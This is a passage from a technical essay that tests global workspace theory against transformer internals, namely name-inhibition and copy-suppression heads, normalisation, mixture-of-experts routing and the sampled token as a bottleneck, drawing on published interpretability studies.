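The heads' separate contests would amount to a single competition if their outcomes were closely linked. An experimenter could test this by strengthening "kettle" in the residual stream and checking whether "Ana" loses weight in most heads, including those whose function has little to do with kettles. Adjacent layers select many of the same positions, but this is weak evidence for a link, because two layers can share most of their 2,048 positions and still give the largest weights to different ones. Forcing all layers to use one selection reduces performance, which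 is evidence against a link.

A system can have local competitions and still have a workspace elsewhere. The visual cortex also has many local competitions, and in global workspace theory their winners must then enter a further one. Attention heads in a transformer could supply candidates for such a further competition, but their softmax is not itself that competition.

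## Suppression and normalisation between candidate representations inside layers

In the neuronal version of global workspace theory, the neurons that code for the winning content inhibit the other workspace neurons. A transformer has no special inhibitory cells, but any component can write a vector that cancels something in the residual stream or steers later components away from it. Researchers have found many components that do this. Most lower the probability of particular words, and several weaken the leading candidate instead of its rivals, the reverse of what the theory describes.

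### Inhibiting a repeated name

The best-studied case comes from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in more than 99 per cent of such sentences. The researchers traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, which act in three main steps.

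1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the last word, "to", four inhibition heads put about half their attention on the second "John" and copy this information into the stream.
3. Three name mover heads, also at "to", form their queries from that stream. The copied information makes the queries match "John" less well, so most of the weight goes to "Mary". The name movers then copy "Mary" towards the output.

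The inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues tested these signals by replacing the inhibition heads' output with the output the same heads produced on altered sentences. The table shows how much higher the right name's final score was than the wrong name's, on average.

| Name signal | Right position signal | Swapped position signal |
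|---|---|---|
| Right name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A logit lead of 3.55 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Swapping both signals makes "John" about 24 times as likely as "Mary". The sentence was the same in both cases, so the information needed to copy "John" was available to the name movers before the swap, and the inhibition heads had only directed attention away from it.

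This is real inhibition with a large effect, but it comes from the repetition of "John", not from "Mary", however strongly the model represents her name. Wang and colleagues also tried passages that mention the right name twice, for example by adding a short sentence about Mary's good day before John hands over the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. If the two names competed in the theory's sense, another mention of Mary should have made the model favour her name more, or at least no less. Wang and colleagues did not fully work out what happens in these sentences, but the result fits a circuit that detects repetition.

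The task is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong.

### Suppressing the favourite

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attend to "Mary" and lower that name's score. They called them negative name movers and guessed that these heads help the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied what one of them, in the eleventh of the 12 layers, does in ordinary text. Its example is the phrase "All's fair in love and".

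1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", simply because "love" is already in the text.
2. The head forms its query from a stream that favours "love", and this query matches the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for words such as "war".

Suppose "love", "war" and "peace" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the head lowers the score of "love" to 0, the probabilities become 21, 58 and 21 per cent. "War" is now the most likely word although its score has not changed, and the probabilities of "war" and "peace" have risen by the same factor.

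McDougall and colleagues checked this account in the head's weights. In a simplified setting, when the stream predicted a token, the head attended most strongly to that token for 96 per cent of the vocabulary. For 85 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token put that token among the ten whose scores fell most. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 77 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions.

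In a workspace with ignition, strong content amplifies itself and inhibits other content. Copy suppression does the opposite: the more strongly the model predicts "love", the more strongly the head attends to it and suppresses it. This head makes GPT-2's predictions less certain, whereas most heads make them more certain. McDougall and colleagues found that, by their measure, it also reduces the model's overconfidence, which most other heads increase, but they note that this may be incidental to why such heads form.

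Some MLP neurons also suppress whole groups of tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points. Past the middle layers, neurons that raise the scores of related tokens became increasingly common. In the final layers, neurons that lower such scores suddenly outnumbered them. One lowers the scores of all tokens that contain an opening bracket, and another lowers the scores of years from 1700 to 2050. The pattern was largely the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

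These suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years tends to fire when a year is likely, which suggests that it adjusts the strength of a prediction rather than removing a weaker candidate. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found similar features in late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one that suppresses "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

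These components come so late that almost nothing else in the forward pass can use the result of their competition, which matters for the comparison with a workspace. Most of the copy suppression head's effect goes straight to the output scores, and only one more layer could read what it writes.

### A remembered fact against the prompt

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that contradict what it has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google", and it favoured the copied answer in 96 per cent of cases.

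Most of the suppression of "Google" came from the same two heads that lower the score of "Mary". They attend to "Google" and reduce its score, but do little to raise the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the copied answer by five, the remembered fact outscored the copied answer in about 50 per cent of cases, up from 4 per cent.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results and then rephrased the second sentence as a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" This change alone raised the share of remembered answers from 5 to 50 per cent. When they also strengthened the two heads, only 175 of 4,329 prompts still produced the copied answer, but more than 1,300 produced neither answer. Suppressing "Google" therefore made every other word more likely, not just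 "Apple", and the model sometimes produced a third word instead.

The two heads also don't control every conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge. In GPT-2, strengthening them changed the outcome only for prompts about cars, computers and the internet, where product names such as "Honda Aviator" often contain the answer. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the two heads that most favoured remembered facts raised the share of remembered answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that heads favouring the prompt and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. In models that also process images, a small set of heads in the upper layers does resolve conflicts between a picture and stored knowledge, according to *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025). But the text experiments suggest that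 different kinds of conflict aren't resolved by the same components, as they should be if every conflict had to pass through one common stage.

The losing answer also stays in the stream. Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream after each layer, to see which words scored highest at that point. The method can mislead in early layers. At the last word, the average scores of both answers rose layer by layer from below 1 to around 15. "Apple" lost because its score grew less than that of "Google".

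Under workspace theory, representations that lose the competition should survive in their own modules, so being able to decode one is not in itself evidence against a workspace. In the experiment by Marti and colleagues, visual areas processed the targets that people missed, but those targets produced no activity in frontal cortex. "Apple" and "Google", by contrast, are in the same residual stream, where any later layer at that position can read both.

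### A default that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues found inhibition between internal features that are less closely tied to single words. They replaced the MLP neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a larger set of more interpretable features, traced how these affect each other, and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

When a user asks a question, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and known answers inhibit them, and the model answers "Basketball". For the made-up name Michael Batkin, the "unable to answer" features stay active, and the model says that it can't find a record of him. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

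The same circuit can cause mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the default response of declining to answer even though the model lacked the answer. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made the model decline.

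This is closer to the theory than copy suppression is, because one internal representation weakens another and changes what the model does next. But the inhibition links particular features that training has connected, like "day" and "night" when they share a dimension. Nothing suggests that the known-name features would also push out unrelated content. The effect also grew gradually as the researchers increased the activation, and there was no clear sign of ignition. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit they found is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

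### Two rhymes at once

The same model can also keep several candidates active at once. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break before this second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

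In a similar medical example, the model was given a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen. Features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, were the strongest, but features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. The model proposed asking about visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. Inhibiting the preeclampsia features made it propose asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

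In binocular rivalry, a person sees either the house or the face at any moment, but the model represented both rhymes and both diagnoses at one position. A workspace theorist could reply that these candidates have not yet competed. The interventions don't settle this. "Habit" may have replaced "rabbit" because "rabbit" had been inhibiting it, or because "habit" was already the second-strongest candidate and the strongest had been removed. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to weaken "rabbit" slightly and measure whether the "habit" features themselves become stronger.

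### Normalisation as a fixed total

One kind of competition affects all contents at a position, whatever they are about. Attention heads and MLPs do not read the residual stream directly. They read a normalised copy, which in GPT-2 is

normalised stream = (stream − its mean) / √(its variance + ε)

The mean and variance are computed over the numbers in the stream at one position, and ε is a very small constant. Apart from a learned rescaling that is the same for every input, the copy has nearly the same vector length however long the stream vector has become.

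Suppose the residual stream holds *k* orthogonal representations of equal length. By Pythagoras's theorem, their sum is √*k* times as long as each one. Normalisation rescales this sum to a fixed length, so each representation is left with 1/√*k* of that length, which is 0.5 for four representations and 0.2 for 25. The squares of these fractions add up to one, much as attention weights do.

If one of the 25 contents becomes five times as strong, the length of the sum rises from 5 to 7. The strong content's share rises from 0.2 to 0.71, and each of the others falls from 0.2 to 0.14, although their own strengths have not changed. A neuron that needs a share of 0.17 to respond to one of these other contents would have responded before the change but no longer does. Normalisation combined with such a threshold meets the rivalry condition, and any content at the position can affect any other.

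The effect is weak in less extreme cases. Doubling one of the 25 contents lowers the others' shares by only about 5 per cent. Normalisation also divides everything, including the noise from overlapping features, by the same number, so the contents remain as easy to tell apart as before. It changes only the copy that a component reads, so the other contents regain their shares if a later layer cancels the strong one.

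The shared denominator in transformer normalisation resembles the one in Reynolds and Heeger's model of the visual cortex. Their constant σ keeps responses to faint stimuli small, but the corresponding constant in transformers, ε, is so small that normalisation scales even a residual stream with a small norm up to full length. As with softmax attention, the resemblance is not evidence that transformers have a workspace.

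Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that seems to weaken all candidate tokens at once through normalisation. It writes a long vector in a direction that has almost no direct effect on any token's score. If the residual stream has a length of 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 14.1 and normalisation shrinks every score by 29 per cent. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.41, 0.71 and 0, and the probabilities change from 67, 24 and 9 per cent to 58, 28 and 14 per cent. When the researchers fixed the neuron at high values, the predictions became less certain, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

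### Winning a word or winning a place

Lindsey and colleagues describe the Batkin case as one pathway outvoting another, and voting also describes most of these mechanisms well. Many components raise or lower the scores of words, and the word with the highest total is the most likely to come next. This doesn't require a stage with limited capacity, because every word in the vocabulary can be a candidate.

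Experiments that remove components support this view. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the lead of the right name fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads began to copy "Mary", and the negative heads suppressed it less, so "Mary" did not depend on a single route to the output that another name could have taken over. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of this compensation to the two negative heads, which had less to suppress once the name movers were gone.

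Compensation also makes experiments on rivalry harder to interpret. If a researcher removes a component that supports one content and another component becomes more active, the second may be supporting the same content rather than a rival one. A better test would change the content itself and measure other contents as well as the next word.

Normalisation provides a baseline for such a test. If an experimenter doubles the strength of one of 25 equally strong contents, normalisation alone should reduce each of the other shares by about 5 per cent. A much larger loss that affects unrelated contents and reaches many later components would be evidence that contents compete for a common stage. A loss confined to related words would be better explained by the kinds of suppression that researchers have already found.

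## Mixture-of-experts routing compared with modules competing for a workspace

In the models described so far, every attention head and every MLP runs at every token, even if another component then cancels its output. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small component called the router activates only a few of them for each token. The experts don't compete for a place in a shared workspace, as the specialists in Baars's global workspace theory do, but in both cases only a few of many specialists are selected. *GW-MoE* (2024), which borrows from the theory to improve the training of mixture-of-experts models, compares the experts to modules in the brain.

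### How a router picks experts

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes a typical design. The attention heads work in the usual way, but an expert layer replaces the MLP and goes through four steps at each position.

1. The router takes the normalised residual stream *u* and computes its dot product with a learned vector *e*ᵢ for each expert. A sigmoid turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.
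2. The *k* experts with the highest scores run, and the others do nothing.
3. The router divides each winner's score by the sum of the winners' scores, so that their weights add up to one.
4. The layer adds the winners' outputs to the stream in proportion to these weights, together with the output of a shared expert that runs for every token.

As formulas:

score of expert *i*: *s*ᵢ = sigmoid(*u* · *e*ᵢ)

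weight of a winner: *g*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (sum of *s* over the *k* winners)

new stream = old stream + shared expert(*u*) + sum over the winners of *g*ᵢ × expertᵢ(*u*)

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and *k* is 2. The first two run, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If the third expert's score rises to 0.7, that expert displaces the second, whose score is still 0.6.

Real layers have far more experts. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with two models from 2026, Kimi K3 and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4*. Kimi, a brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduced K3 as the first open model of its size (Kimi, 2026).

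| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with experts | 58 of 61 | 61 of 61 | 92 of 93 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 896 |
| Routed experts that run per token and layer | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Parameters, total | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 37 billion | 49 billion | 104 billion |

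The last two rows show why companies build models this way. Kimi K3 can store what it has learned in 2.8 trillion parameters but uses less than 4 per cent of them on any one token, which saves a lot of computation.

### Spreading the wins

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few favourites. An expert that wins early gets more training, improves, and wins more often, while the others hardly learn anything. Experts also sit on different chips, so a popular one keeps the rest waiting. Designers therefore balance the load. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, the older method adds a penalty to the training objective. In a simple version with one winner per token, it is proportional to

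number of experts × sum over experts of (share of tokens received × average router probability)

With four experts, this comes to 1 if they share the tokens equally and to 4 if one expert gets everything.

The penalty can make the model worse, because it conflicts with the goal of predicting text well. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a bias for each expert instead, which the router adds to the expert's score when it selects experts but not when it computes their weights. After each training step, the bias goes down a little for overloaded experts and up a little for underloaded ones. An expert with a score of 0.70 and a bias of −0.05 then ranks below one with a score of 0.67 and no bias. DeepSeek-V3 still adds a very weak penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text.

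In one comparison in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the busiest expert received 94 per cent more tokens than the average expert under the penalty, but only 3 per cent more with biases. The prediction error was about the same. Kimi K3 instead sets the allocation directly from quantiles of the router's scores.

Load balancing makes experts win about equally often, regardless of how well each one suits the input. Global workspace theory has no equivalent, since a module should win access to the workspace only as often as it has something important to contribute. The Conscious Turing Machine of Blum and Blum also adjusts its processors' ratings through learning, but it does this so that the ratings track the value of what the processors submit.

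Load balancing evens out the use of experts only on average over many tokens. For any single token, some experts still win and others lose, just as a handicap race still has a winner although the better horses carry extra weight. Balancing therefore still allows experts to compete, but it undermines the idea that winning marks something as important to the whole system.

### Places for tokens

Some designs also limit how many tokens each expert can process. Google's Switch Transformer, from 2021, made this method well known:

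capacity of an expert = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

A batch is the set of tokens that the hardware processes together. With 1,000 tokens, ten experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has places for 125 tokens. If the router sends 160 tokens to one expert, the software drops the extra 35, so they skip the expert and their residual streams continue to the next layer unchanged. Raising the capacity factor reduces the number of dropped tokens but leaves more places empty.

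Tokens do compete for an expert's limited places, since a token that gets one may keep another out. But in simple implementations, the tokens that come last in the batch are dropped, whether or not they matter, and Tait and colleagues explicitly exclude such queues from their markers of a workspace. A batch can also contain unrelated texts, so a word in one person's question might lose its place because of a word in someone else's. A dropped token also loses only some processing, and the next layer can still read everything in its residual stream, whereas content that fails to enter a global workspace stays unavailable to most of the system.

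In expert-choice routing, which Yanqi Zhou and colleagues at Google proposed in 2022, experts select tokens instead of tokens selecting experts. Each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, say 100 out of 1,000. This fills every expert exactly without any balancing, but one token may get five experts while another gets none. Of the routing methods, this is the closest to workspace theory, because tokens with higher scores displace those with lower scores. It differs from the theory in that each expert selects separately, so the experts need not select the same tokens. If they all did, those tokens would gain something like access to the whole layer.

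Expert-choice routing also has a practical problem in language models. An expert needs the whole text to rank its tokens, but a model that is generating text has only the words so far. If later words influence the ranking during training, the ranking leaks information about what the model is supposed to predict. DeepSeek-V3's router instead picks experts for each token separately and drops no tokens in training or in use, so tokens don't compete for places.

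### The contest runs the other way

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the entry of information into the workspace "uptake." *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) summarizes the theory as having the processors' *outputs* compete at this stage, so the modules have already processed their inputs.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the content is already in the residual stream, and the experts compete to receive it. As a reader commenting on Larissa Schiavo's newsletter noticed, the router therefore selects experts before they have computed anything. In Baars's auditorium, someone would read the blackboard, pick eight of the 256 experts to work on it, and leave the rest idle.

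Visual areas in Marti and colleagues' experiment processed even the targets that people missed. But an expert that the router doesn't select produces no result, so a mixture-of-experts layer has no counterpart to the unconscious processing that global workspace theory contrasts with conscious access.

It may not matter whether selection happens before or after the experts compute their outputs, because picking an expert also determines what gets written to the stream. If the router activates an expert that has learned about kitchens rather than one that has learned about courtrooms, information about kitchens is added to the stream. The router's score could then be a forecast of how useful each expert's output would be, and competition between forecasts might have the same effect as competition between results.

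The rivalry condition gives a way to check this. If an experimenter doubles one expert's output, then by the formula that layer still selects the same experts with the same weights, because neither the selection nor the weights depend on any expert's output. Two experts with contradictory outputs can both be selected, and their outputs are added together rather than competing for entry.

When the training of DeepSeek-V4 became unstable, its engineers separated routing from computation by choosing experts with an older version of the network's parameters while computing with the current version. They report that this stabilised training without harming performance.

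The router chooses experts before they run because comparing their results would require running all 256 and throwing most of the results away, which would defeat the purpose of the design. In *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (2025), Ang Lv and colleagues proposed a compromise in which every expert computes the first part of its response and only those with the strongest partial responses finish. This is much closer to workspace theory, since an expert's own activity affects whether it is selected. But the experts still compete to continue computing rather than to enter a workspace, and the finished outputs are still added together.

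### One small contest per layer

DeepSeek-V3 has a separate router in each of its 58 expert layers, and each router selects eight experts for every token. One token therefore has 464 winning experts, and a text of 1,000 tokens involves 58,000 separate contests. For Kimi K3, the Kimi model card implies 1,472 winners per token. Winning in layer 10 gives an expert no advantage in layer 11, which has a different set of experts. Routing therefore fails the common stage condition even if one accepts experts as the contestants, because each layer holds its own contest.

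Routing depends on the current state because the router's input is the residual stream, which earlier layers have written to. The first three layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an exception. There, a fixed rule assigns each token in the vocabulary to six experts, so "the" goes to the same six whatever the text is about. Most experts in those layers are still idle for any given token, so sparse activation alone isn't evidence of competition.

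### What the experts specialise in

The comparison also assumes that experts are specialists, but early analyses did not find experts devoted to subjects such as medicine or law. Albert Jiang and colleagues (2024) checked which experts processed which kinds of text in Mixtral, a Mistral AI model with eight experts per layer, of which two run. Experts were chosen in similar proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles. The choices followed syntax more than subject. Indentation in computer code, for example, tended to go to the same experts.

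Load balancing may be part of the reason. If code makes up 30 per cent of the text and there are ten experts with equal loads, code has to occupy about three of them, while a subject with 1 per cent of the text has to share an expert with others. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) avoids this conflict by training on equal amounts of text in languages with different scripts. Even there, digits, punctuation and names belong to no particular language, and a classifier guessing the language from single tokens was right only 79 per cent of the time. DeepSeek found that experts specialised more under its looser balancing, which evens out loads over a whole batch instead of within each text.

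*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes a different explanation for the missing specialists, which is that each expert specialises in several narrow, largely unrelated topics. To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick a given expert, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features should all fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if they were a random collection.

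The average was 11.3 groups in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller model. So experts are slightly more coherent than chance, but far from having a single subject. These numbers come from one late layer in each model, and other layers may differ. The features predicted routing fairly well, so the choices are unlikely to be arbitrary.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert because they rarely occur together, for the same reason that features can share dimensions in the residual stream. Small training batches could increase this sharing. If a batch is mostly about medicine and all experts must receive equal loads, the router has to spread the medical text over all of them.

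*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion by looking for narrow tasks instead of subjects. In its examples, experts in early layers handle parts of words, those in middle layers handle syntax, those in deeper layers handle knowledge of particular fields, and those in late layers handle formatting. One OLMoE expert responds to patent and legal citations. The two findings are compatible, because an expert could do several precise but unrelated jobs.

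If so, the specialists may be smaller than the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that different neurons responded to the same tokens in different domains, although the experts containing those neurons served several domains. Vocabulary can't explain the difference, since the tokens were the same. But only 6 to 11 tokens occurred in all 18 groups of text, so this part of the evidence comes from a few very common tokens.

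Removing experts is another way to look for specialists. A person with damage to the brain areas for recognising faces can lose that ability and keep most others. If an expert were a module like this, removing it should also cause a narrow loss. Most studies that remove experts, however, aim to make models smaller. REAP, a method from 2025, ranks experts by how much they contribute when the router picks them, and removes the lowest. Its developers at the chip company Cerebras removed half of the experts in a large coding model, and it still wrote code almost as well as before. *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) compares REAP with removing experts at random and with rules meant to preserve a broader range of experts.

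A result like REAP's could mean that the deleted experts duplicated the ones that stayed, or that they specialised in things other than code. A test on code alone can't distinguish these explanations. The router also replaces a missing expert with the next-highest scorer, so the model still runs the full number of experts for every token, and the substitute may hide the loss. A better experiment would remove one expert at a time and test the model on many unrelated tasks.

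Even an expert with a clear specialty would be a very small module. The theory's modules do substantial work, such as recognising a face, over many steps, whereas an expert is a single MLP in one layer and performs one step. If something in a language model recognises legal citations from start to finish, it probably involves attention heads and experts in several layers.

### Experts around a shared stream

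The analogy is strongest when the residual stream is treated as the workspace, the experts as modules, and routing as the way the workspace calls on them. The experts in a layer run in parallel without access to each other's results. They all read the stream at their position, and whatever the selected experts write there is available to every expert in later layers. Routing also resembles the 1998 model by Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, in which workspace neurons amplified some modules and suppressed others. The router compares the stream with all 256 experts, so one might say that every expert receives the stream's content and only the relevant ones respond.

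*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) rejects the analogy because mixture-of-experts models have specialisation but no limited workspace and no broadcast back to the modules. The claim about broadcast is too strong, because later experts at the same position receive what earlier ones wrote. The claim about the workspace is right, because the residual stream would have to be that workspace, and contents don't generally compete to enter it. All eight selected experts add their outputs to the stream, and the experts at "kettle" and at "Ana" write to different streams.

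The residual stream would be just as shared without a router, because every MLP in an ordinary transformer also reads from and writes to it. Routing reduces the computation needed but doesn't add a workspace. The sharing is less complete in Kimi K3, where layers selectively retrieve the results of earlier layers, whereas an ordinary stream adds them all up.

Baars's experts need a public blackboard because the system can't predict which of them will need a message. Routing, by contrast, works only if one dot product per expert is enough to make that prediction, so that the other experts can be left out. *GW-MoE* deals with the cases where the prediction is poor. When the router is uncertain about a token, with no clear winner among the experts, the method sends that token to all of them during fine-tuning, so that whichever ones the router later picks will have learned from it.

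## The sampled token as the narrowest channel

Processing each token involves thousands of separate competitions in attention heads and routers, but each forward pass ends in a single competition among possible next tokens. The software draws one token and discards the rest, so this competition is strictly winner-take-all. It then adds the chosen token to the text, where all the model's later computation can use it. The sampled token is therefore the first candidate bottleneck that is narrow, competitive and shared.

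### Seventeen bits

Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Picking one takes about 17 bits, because 2^17 is roughly 131,000. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the residual stream that produces the token consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits, almost 3,900 times as many. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a stream of 2,560 numbers and gets a ratio of about 2,700.

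These ratios overstate the loss, because a stream can't use every bit to hold separate readable content. By the earlier estimate, a stream of this width has room for about 37 active features out of a million possible ones. Specifying which 37 are active, without their strengths, takes about 600 bits, still 35 times what a token can carry. The final state may favour several next steps, or leave open which of them is right, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that this information is lost when the software picks a word.

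Formally, the sampled token meets all four conditions. Each position holds one token, drawn from 128,000 candidates. The candidates' probabilities add up to one, so when one becomes more likely, the others become less likely. Every layer at the next position processes the drawn token, and attention heads at all later positions can attend to it. The existing text affects which token is drawn next. The draw follows the same rule as the tournament in Blum and Blum's Conscious Turing Machine, with *e* to the power of a token's score as its intensity.

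### A million bits around it

However, later positions can also read the key-value cache. For each position, Llama 3 8B stores

32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions × 2 = 65,536 numbers

The factor of 2 is for keys and values. The model has 32 attention heads per layer, but groups of four share one set of keys and values to save memory.

| At one position in Llama 3 8B | Numbers | Bits |
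|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 1 choice out of 128,000 | 17 |
| Residual stream after the last layer | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Key-value cache | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |

The cache thus has more than 60,000 times the capacity of the token, and it can keep content available that the token doesn't carry. Suppose the software draws "stove" after "Ana put the kettle on the", although "table" was also likely. "Table" doesn't appear in the text, but much of the internal state that made it likely is still in the cache, where heads at "stove" can retrieve it.

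*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contrasts this with human working memory, which has no such lossless store and degrades within seconds. A language model doesn't need to keep content active to use it later, so it is wrong to describe the model's memory as having a 17-bit bottleneck.

### Up through the cache, down through the token

Because a forward pass contains no loop, the cache never brings a result back to lower layers, as the token does. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, therefore distinguish two channels between positions. A result that layer 20 computes at the last "the" can travel in two ways:

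- **Through the cache:** layer 20 at "the" → layers 21 to 32 at "stove" and later words
- **Through the token:** layer 20 at "the" → layers 21 to 32 at "the" → the word "stove" → layers 1 to 32 at "stove" and later words

The cache carries the result in detail, but only to the upper layers. The lower layers receive only the word, through the sampled token, which reaches every layer. The last layer's contribution is never cached, because no attention head reads it.

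This matters when a model computes a result in a late layer but needs it in an earlier one. To name the capital of the country where a physicist was born, the model must identify the country and then look up its capital. If it identifies the country only in layer 28, the layers that could look up the capital may already have run. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Eden Biran and colleagues copied such late representations back into an earlier layer, which corrected up to 66 per cent of the failures.

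Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, showed the effect of this limit in small models. In one task, the model received an agent's starting position on a grid and 100 moves, and had to work out where the agent ended up. If a transformer updates the position after every move, each update sits at least one layer above the previous one, so the model soon runs out of layers. The ordinary transformer got 68 per cent right, while a version in which every layer could read a summary of all layers at earlier positions got 100 per cent. On short programs with three variables, the scores were 33.7 and 99.1 per cent, and giving the ordinary model eight layers instead of four raised its score only to 47.4 per cent.

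A model that writes out its reasoning can get around the limit by putting each intermediate result into the text, where the lowest layers can start from it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that producing tokens and reading them back may be one way a model computes with its workspace. On this view, processing can continue for any number of steps, but at each step everything that returns to the lowest layers has to pass through a very narrow channel, the sampled token.

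### Feeding back more than a word

Latent reasoning widens that channel by giving the model a richer vector, instead of a single token, as its next input at intermediate steps. The model then returns to ordinary words for the answer. If the token forces a model to commit to one content at a time, latent reasoning should let the model carry several at once.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the final state of the stream, a vector, straight back to the first layer. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on written reasoning, then gradually replaced the written steps with these vectors. The questions used invented categories. For example, if every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket, is Rex the dax a blicket or a gorple? A model that reasons in writing has to continue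 with either wug or zug, and may choose zug, which doesn't lead to the answer. Coconut got more answers right than written reasoning, and its accuracy improved as it used more vectors. Hao and colleagues concluded that a single vector can hold several possible next steps, which the model explores in parallel.

In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Hanlin Zhu and colleagues show that the idea can work in principle by constructing a two-layer transformer that determines whether one point in a network can be reached from another. Its first vector represents all points one step from the start, its second adds those two steps away, and so on. It needs at most as many vectors as the network's diameter (the length of the longest of the shortest routes between two points), while following single paths takes quadratically more steps. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains how training can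 produce this behaviour. In a simplified model, the score that drives the search stays bounded during training, so the model doesn't put so much weight on one route that it drops the rest.

Other methods mix words. *Soft Thinking* (2025) weights the embedding of each candidate by its probability. If "stove", "table" and "shelf" have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, the next input is

0.67 × "stove" + 0.24 × "table" + 0.09 × "shelf"

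*Multiplex Thinking* (2026) makes the channel's width adjustable by drawing *K* tokens and merging them, where *K* = 1 is ordinary sampling. With *K* = 3, the draws might produce "stove" twice and "table" once.

### One word wins anyway

*Soft Thinking* reports higher accuracy and shorter reasoning without extra training, and attributes this to exploring several paths at once. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested the method on three 32-billion-parameter models and found it did worse than ordinary sampling. The table gives average scores over eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

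| Model | Sampled token | Most likely token | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| QwQ | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

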